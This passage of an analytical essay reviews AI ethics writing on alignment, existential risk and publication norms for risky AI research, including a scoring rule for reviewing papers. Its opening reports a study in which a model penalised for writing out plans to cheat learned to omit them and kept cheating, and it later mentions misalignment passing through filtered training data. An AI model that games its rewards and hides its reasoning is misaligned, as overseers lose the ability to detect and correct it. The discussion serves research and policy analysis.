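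Penalising a model for revealing such tricks in its reasoning can hide them without stopping them. The OpenAI model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and that reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat. When Baker and colleagues penalised it for writing such plans, it eventually learned to leave them out but continued to cheat.

### Two looser meanings of "alignment"

Elsewhere in Volume 1, the summary "Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics" says that people usually discuss alignment in connection with future general AI, but that it also matters for today's narrow systems. Its examples are software that imposes punishing work schedules, video sites that exploit people's attention and pricing that charges poorer customers more.

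Facebook tried to do better by promoting "meaningful" interactions instead of just counting likes, shares and comments. It asked panels of users what they found meaningful but didn't publish its evaluation of the change. The summary recommends involving users in choosing metrics and revising the metrics regularly.

This overlaps with specification gaming, since in both cases a measurable target stands in for something people care about. But a pricing algorithm that overcharges the poor may be doing exactly what its owner wants, in which case the remedy is to change who sets the target. The Lego designers had no such conflict of interest, and they knew what they wanted but failed to specify it.

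Volume 2 uses "aligning" in yet another sense in its summary of a paper on Maia, a chess program. Maia's designers trained the kind of neural network used in the champion program AlphaZero on human games, so that it predicted the move a person of a given skill would make instead of the best move. They also trained a network to predict serious blunders. The paper calls this "aligning" AI with human behaviour. Maia could make a good chess tutor, but imitation is a poor general goal for alignment, because people who ask a machine for advice don't usually want it to repeat their mistakes.

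### Etzioni's four warning signs

Volume 1 discusses existential risk directly in a summary of an article by Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. It is only two paragraphs long and appears outside the risk chapter, among short pieces on the future of AI ethics. According to the summary, many newcomers think existential risk is immediate and others dismiss it altogether, while Etzioni offers a "middle path". He proposes four developments that would show human-level AI was approaching, like canaries collapsing in a coal mine. Some of them have now partly or wholly happened:

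- Machines that set their own learning problems. A learner driver decides what to practise, notices mistakes and uses an instructor's advice. Etzioni thought no machine came close to this. Andrew Zhao and colleagues have since described, in *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model that invents its own coding exercises, favours those it can learn most from and improves by solving them. But people decided what kinds of exercise it could set. This sign has partly appeared.
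- Self-driving cars as good as human drivers. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within approved areas. This has partly happened too.
- AI doctors. Etzioni wanted a system that could interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their system, AMIE, diagnosed more accurately than primary-care doctors in typed consultations. The patients were actors, so the result is impressive but doesn't meet his whole test.
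- Limited versions of the Turing test. Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit in his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa couldn't say what to do. He would have counted a substantive conversation on a rich topic as a warning sign, and chatbots have managed that for years.

Volume 1 makes Etzioni sound more neutral than he was. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls him a noted sceptic of AI risk. In his full article, he says that talk of superintelligence without such signs distracts from problems like discrimination in sentencing and credit scoring, and that there will be "ample time" to design off-switches once a sign appears. The institute's summary leaves out both claims.

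The promise of ample time is the weakest part of the article. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a LessWrong post that reproduces the article with objections, points out that a system able to do everything a doctor does would already be close to human-level AI. If preparation takes many years, waiting for that sign is like refusing to fund pandemic preparedness until a local outbreak starts spreading. *New article from Oren Etzioni* is a little more hopeful, because anyone who deploys AI doctors and driverless cars must first solve limited versions of the safety problem, though the solutions might not work for more general systems. Etzioni's charge of distraction was conditional on the absence of warning signs, and at least one has now appeared.

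*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) sets out a method for identifying early warning signs without relying on Etzioni's list. Cremer and Whittlestone tried it on progress towards high-level machine intelligence and on uses of AI that could undermine democracy, so it can serve people focused on either near-term or long-term concerns.

### Superintelligence and wages

Volume 1's longest discussion of a catastrophic outcome is in its summary of a paper by the economist Anton Korinek. The summary runs to more than five pages, but only the last two paragraphs concern superintelligence. The rest explains why markets may produce too much automation. Workers get more from a job than a wage, such as company and a sense of purpose, and an employer who replaces them ignores that part of the loss. Governments could in theory compensate the people who lose out, but redistribution has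 costs of its own and often doesn't happen. Korinek therefore wants to steer innovation, for example by taxing labour less and automation more.

Those last two paragraphs contain the argument that wages could fall below subsistence once machines do all work more cheaply than people. The summary therefore raises "questions of human survival".

This argument doesn't require a machine to disobey anyone. The summary compares the process to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips because making them is its only goal. In the economic version, people gradually lose control of their lives as they lose control of resources. But low wages alone wouldn't kill anyone who also received rent, dividends or a state income. The danger therefore depends on who owns the machines and whether the owners share the proceeds, which are familiar questions in harms-focused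 ethics.

### Yampolskiy on unpredictability

Volume 2 gives three paragraphs near the end of its risk chapter to an article by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can reliably predict every step a sufficiently intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goal. People can't consider all the options open to a system that knows more than they do, just as someone in the tenth century couldn't have imagined what people can do today. The designers of an advanced agent may therefore have to approve it without knowing what it will decide.

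Yampolskiy supports this with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science showing that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, especially ones engineers have designed to make such proofs possible. An outcome can also be predictable when the steps leading to it are not. For example, a beginner can't guess a chess champion's next move but can safely predict that the champion will win. Being able to predict that an AI system will achieve its goal is reassuring only if the goal is the right one, so Yampolskiy's argument makes alignment more important but doesn't show that it is impossible.

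According to the summary's conclusion, AI could become complex enough to threaten human safety, so AI safety deserves investigation. This is unusually direct for the series, although the opinion may be Yampolskiy's rather than the institute's. In his introduction to the chapter, Gupta applies the same point about unpredictability to current systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

### Alignment in Volume 4

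By April 2021, large language models had brought alignment into more ordinary discussions of AI. Volume 4 summarises a workshop on GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model, whose participants wanted research specifically on aligning such models with human values. They thought this would matter more as larger models began to show something like general intelligence. In their opening remarks to the chapter, Heath and her co-authors describe the workshop paper only as a review of language technology and its possible effects on society. Another summary in the chapter has "AI safety" in its title but mainly concerns military AI and how rival powers might avoid accidents and miscalculation.

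The fullest treatment of alignment in the first four volumes is "The Hard Problem of Aligning AI to Human Values", an essay by two outsiders, Connor Leahy and Stella Biderman. Leahy and Biderman led EleutherAI, an online group that was building public models similar to GPT-3. The essay takes up about three pages of the closing chapter, where the institute prints contributions from people its readers have nominated.

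Leahy and Biderman start from a standard complaint in AI ethics, that language models repeat the prejudices in their training data. Many people proposed filtering the data more carefully, but Leahy and Biderman reply that a model which becomes dangerous merely by reading unethical material is "broken at its core". A decent person can read propaganda and become better at opposing it, and they want AI that can do the same. They admit that nobody has an algorithm for this, but they warn of disastrous consequences if increasingly influential systems don't become more ethical.

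Later research partly supports them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model can become misaligned itself, even after a filter has removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect appeared when both models had the same starting point. But filtering has narrower uses. Biderman herself co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which found that removing text related to biological weapons from a model's training data made it much harder to teach the model that material afterwards.

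The essay also shares much with harms-focused ethics. Leahy and Biderman insist that somebody decides each model is good enough to deploy, and that others should judge this decision morally. They accuse OpenAI of treating GPT-3 as too dangerous for the public but safe enough for Microsoft to sell. EleutherAI had meanwhile published a similar but much smaller model for anyone to download, and was training larger ones, so that researchers could study such systems and learn to align them.

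## Rules for publishing risky AI research: the 2020 report Heath co-wrote

OpenAI and EleutherAI disagreed about whether anyone should be able to download a powerful language model. Heath had already co-written a report on this kind of decision, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). It is the closest link between her work and concerns about catastrophic risk, because it deals with research that could do great harm once other people can use it.

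Heath is one of the report's three primary contacts, with Abhishek Gupta and Camylle Lanteigne, another researcher at the institute. The report is based on the staff's analysis and on two public workshops that the institute held on 13 and 20 May 2020 with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and research groups. Individual passages are unsigned, so it is impossible to tell which ideas were Heath's.

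### GPT-2 and staged release

The Partnership took up the subject because of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI introduced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any topic. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it withheld the full model and released a much smaller version with a technical paper. OpenAI wasn't sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment.

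In May 2019 OpenAI settled on a "staged release" of GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the versions released in February, May and August had 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed in November.

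OpenAI had by then seen "no strong evidence of misuse", according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Its partners at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. But the lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, since the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI also couldn't keep the technology to itself. More than five groups told the company they had replicated GPT-2, and by August the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version five times as large.

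Vanya Cohen, who recreated the model as a recent graduate, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding it did more to slow work on countermeasures than to prevent copying. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the experiment by saying that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

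A few weeks after the announcement, the Partnership and OpenAI invited AI researchers to a dinner where they acted as the review panel of an imaginary company. As Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research*, the guests had to decide whether to publish breakthroughs such as software that finds security flaws automatically. In a survey of 20 researchers afterwards, some favoured openness almost always, some wanted review before publication and others preferred sharing within trusted groups, but they agreed that any restrictions should be the same across the field. The Montreal workshops took up that problem a year later.

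### What the institute proposed

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) opens its report by arguing that seemingly innocuous research has had terrible consequences, citing the eugenics movement and the atomic bombing of Japan in 1945. The eugenics movement used science to justify discrimination, a harm similar to those in Heath's signed work, while the atomic bomb is an example of catastrophic risk.

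The atomic bomb, however, is an awkward example for a report about journals and conferences, because no journal editor could have stopped the Manhattan Project by rejecting a paper. The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* describes the project as perhaps the most extreme case of secrecy in research.

Most of the institute's recent examples involve discrimination. One is a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Researchers pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw it, and the institute concluded that journals needed more filters. But according to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), Springer said it had only been considering the paper and ultimately rejected it, so the existing filter may have worked.

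One of the institute's six recommendations was that every AI conference and journal should require an impact statement, in which researchers discuss the good and bad effects their work could have on society. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had just introduced such a rule. The institute worried that these statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research, so it wanted researchers to think about the effects before starting a project. It also suggested that they publish their expected results in advance, as many psychologists do.

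Another recommendation was a network of peers to assess the risks and benefits of new models. They could use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. A reviewer might imagine being a person whom a facial recognition system often misidentifies. This works well for noticing harms that fall only on some groups, but it helps less with a disaster that would kill everyone, because the reviewer would be a victim in any position.

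The institute also wanted AI research to have a category like "dual use research of concern" in the life sciences. The World Health Organization uses this term for research that is meant to do good but could easily be misapplied to do harm. Researchers might need special authorisation for such work, or face a longer review before publishing it.

The life sciences have not solved the problem either. An American biosecurity board once recommended removing parts of some bird flu research, then reversed its advice after seeing a revised manuscript. In 2018 a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox, although microbiologists feared that it could help someone recreate smallpox.

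### How the scoring rule works

The institute's most precise proposal was a way to decide which papers need more scrutiny. Editors would draw up a list of risks and give each one a weight according to how dangerous its consequences could be. Each reviewer would pick the relevant risks and score their likelihood from 0 to 5. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each reviewer, multiply each risk's weight by its likelihood score and add up the results.
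2. Average the reviewers' totals.
3. Compare the average with a threshold set in advance.

A paper above the threshold could face rejection, review by outside experts or stricter conditions for publication.

The table applies the rule to two imaginary papers, one on facial recognition and one on a model that designs proteins. All its numbers are invented, and the threshold is 20.

| Paper and risk | Weight | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
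|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition: wrongful arrests | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Facial recognition: stalking | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Facial recognition: total** | | **29** | **28** | **18** |
| Protein design: a man-made pandemic | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Protein design: total** | | **20** | **20** | **0** |

The facial recognition paper averages 25 and gets more scrutiny. The protein paper averages 13.3 and passes, although a pandemic has five times the weight of a wrongful arrest. With those likelihood scores, the pandemic's weight would have to exceed 30 for the paper to cross the threshold.

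A larger weight solves only part of the problem, because a scale from 0 to 5 is too coarse for rare events. Suppose the protein paper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a pandemic that kills a million people. That is an average of a thousand deaths, which is surely worse than some wrongful arrests. But if 5 means near certainty and each point is worth about 20 percentage points, that chance rounds to 0, and multiplying it by a larger weight changes nothing. If reviewers instead give a 1 to every conceivable disaster, a very large weight will hold up harmless papers too.

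Averaging can also hide a warning. If reviewer C were a virologist who gave the pandemic a 2 while the others gave it 0, the average would still be 13.3, even though the only reviewer who understood the danger was worried. Conversely, if a conscientious reviewer listed ten trivial risks, each with a weight of 1 and a likelihood of 3, their score would total 30. The formula also leaves out benefits, which the institute wanted reviewers to consider elsewhere in the process.

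The Montreal AI Ethics Institute acknowledged that the rule could wrongly classify a model as low risk, but thought it unrealistic to apply the strictest standards to every paper when there were so many. It suggested that publishers track false positives and adjust the rule over time. Tracking false positives would show publishers how many harmless papers they had delayed, but not which dangerous ones they had missed, and missing even one could be catastrophic.

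The dual-use category could fill this gap. If editors sent all research on making pathogens more transmissible to specialists, regardless of its total, they would no longer have to weigh an unlikely catastrophe against likely, modest harms. The institute put both ideas in the same recommendation but didn't explain how they would work together.

The Partnership avoided a numerical score in its 2021 white paper, which lists the Montreal workshop among its consultations. It proposed that ordinary reviewers judge how seriously authors had considered the consequences of their work, and that a separate panel judge whether the work was too dangerous to publish. It also warned against relying only on the risks authors disclose, since this would reward them for hiding the worst ones.

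### Drawbacks and replies

The institute discussed seven possible drawbacks of stricter norms. One was a "black market" for research, in which people whose papers were rejected would publish elsewhere and escape expert criticism. The institute replied that most AI researchers work for universities or companies and need respected publications to advance their careers, so few would have a reason to publish that way.

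This is a fair point about young academics, but it has little bearing on the companies that build the most capable systems. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on its own website, so a conference committee could not have stopped the announcement. The point also has little bearing on people planning an attack, because they don't need a publication record.

The institute also argued that publication in a prestigious journal gives dangerous work a seal of approval, and that a rejected paper would get little attention. But it complained in the same passage that dubious studies from preprint servers and low-quality journals had received wide media coverage. Rejection by a good journal may therefore limit a paper's audience less than the institute hoped.

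The institute took gatekeeping more seriously. Any body with the power to withhold research could use that power to exclude people, and stricter rules might be especially hard on new researchers in countries with little AI research. The institute proposed more diverse reviewers, a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each decision, and appeals to a second committee.

A public list would make discrimination easier to detect, but if the research is dangerous, the list could also show people what is worth stealing or reproducing. The Partnership saw a similar danger in published discussions of misuse and suggested removing sensitive parts. Editors could do the same with the list, but that would make their reasons harder for outsiders to check.

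Finally, the institute feared that powerful organisations would use safety as an excuse. A company could withhold evidence of its model's faults and call this responsible release, or an editor could exaggerate the "harms" of work by marginalised researchers to suppress it. The institute did not reply separately to this objection, though its appeals process might help with biased editors. An appeal to a journal would not help a researcher whose employer blocks a paper before submission, which is close to what Timnit Gebru's supporters said happened at Google later that year.

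The institute responded to the complaint that stricter norms would constrain innovation, writing that "understanding the tail risks of innovation is critical". Tail risks are unlikely but extreme outcomes, and people who worry about catastrophe use the term. But the report doesn't discuss superintelligence or loss of control over AI. The dangers it describes come from what people do with research, such as building discriminatory software or attacking a model's security.

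Publication rules would be a limited defence against loss of control. They could slow the spread of dangerous methods, but a company can train and use a system without publishing anything about it. The rules could also do damage if they delayed alignment research. OpenAI had made this distinction in its charter, where it predicted that it would publish less of its research in general but share more of its safety work.

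### What conferences and companies did later

NeurIPS soon softened its rule on impact statements. Its 2020 call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, made them compulsory and allowed rejection on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality. A year later, the conference encouraged a statement on negative effects but no longer required one, and it gave authors a checklist and ethics guidelines (Blodgett, Diakopoulos and colleagues, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation*, 2022). When it announced the checklist, NeurIPS (2021) still called the previous year's changes a "huge step forward".

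NeurIPS still uses the checklist. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) does not require a section on broader impacts, but says authors should still consider possible harms and release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. Any discussion of harms counts toward the paper's normal page limit, which leaves less room for the results.

Ethics reviewers mostly see papers that the main reviewers have flagged, and they only advise. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) says it reserves rejection for rare, gross violations of its code of ethics. Under the institute's proposal, by contrast, a high enough score could lead to immediate rejection.

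Meanwhile, companies have made the more consequential decisions themselves. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, is chief executive of Anthropic. In April 2026 the company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

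A head start makes more sense for hacking than it did for fake text, because someone who finds a software flaw can usually warn whoever maintains the program and give them time to fix it. The Partnership pointed out that realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human perception, so there is nobody to notify. But Anthropic chose who received early access, and organisations outside the programme had to wait. The institute had worried about this kind of gatekeeping in 2020.
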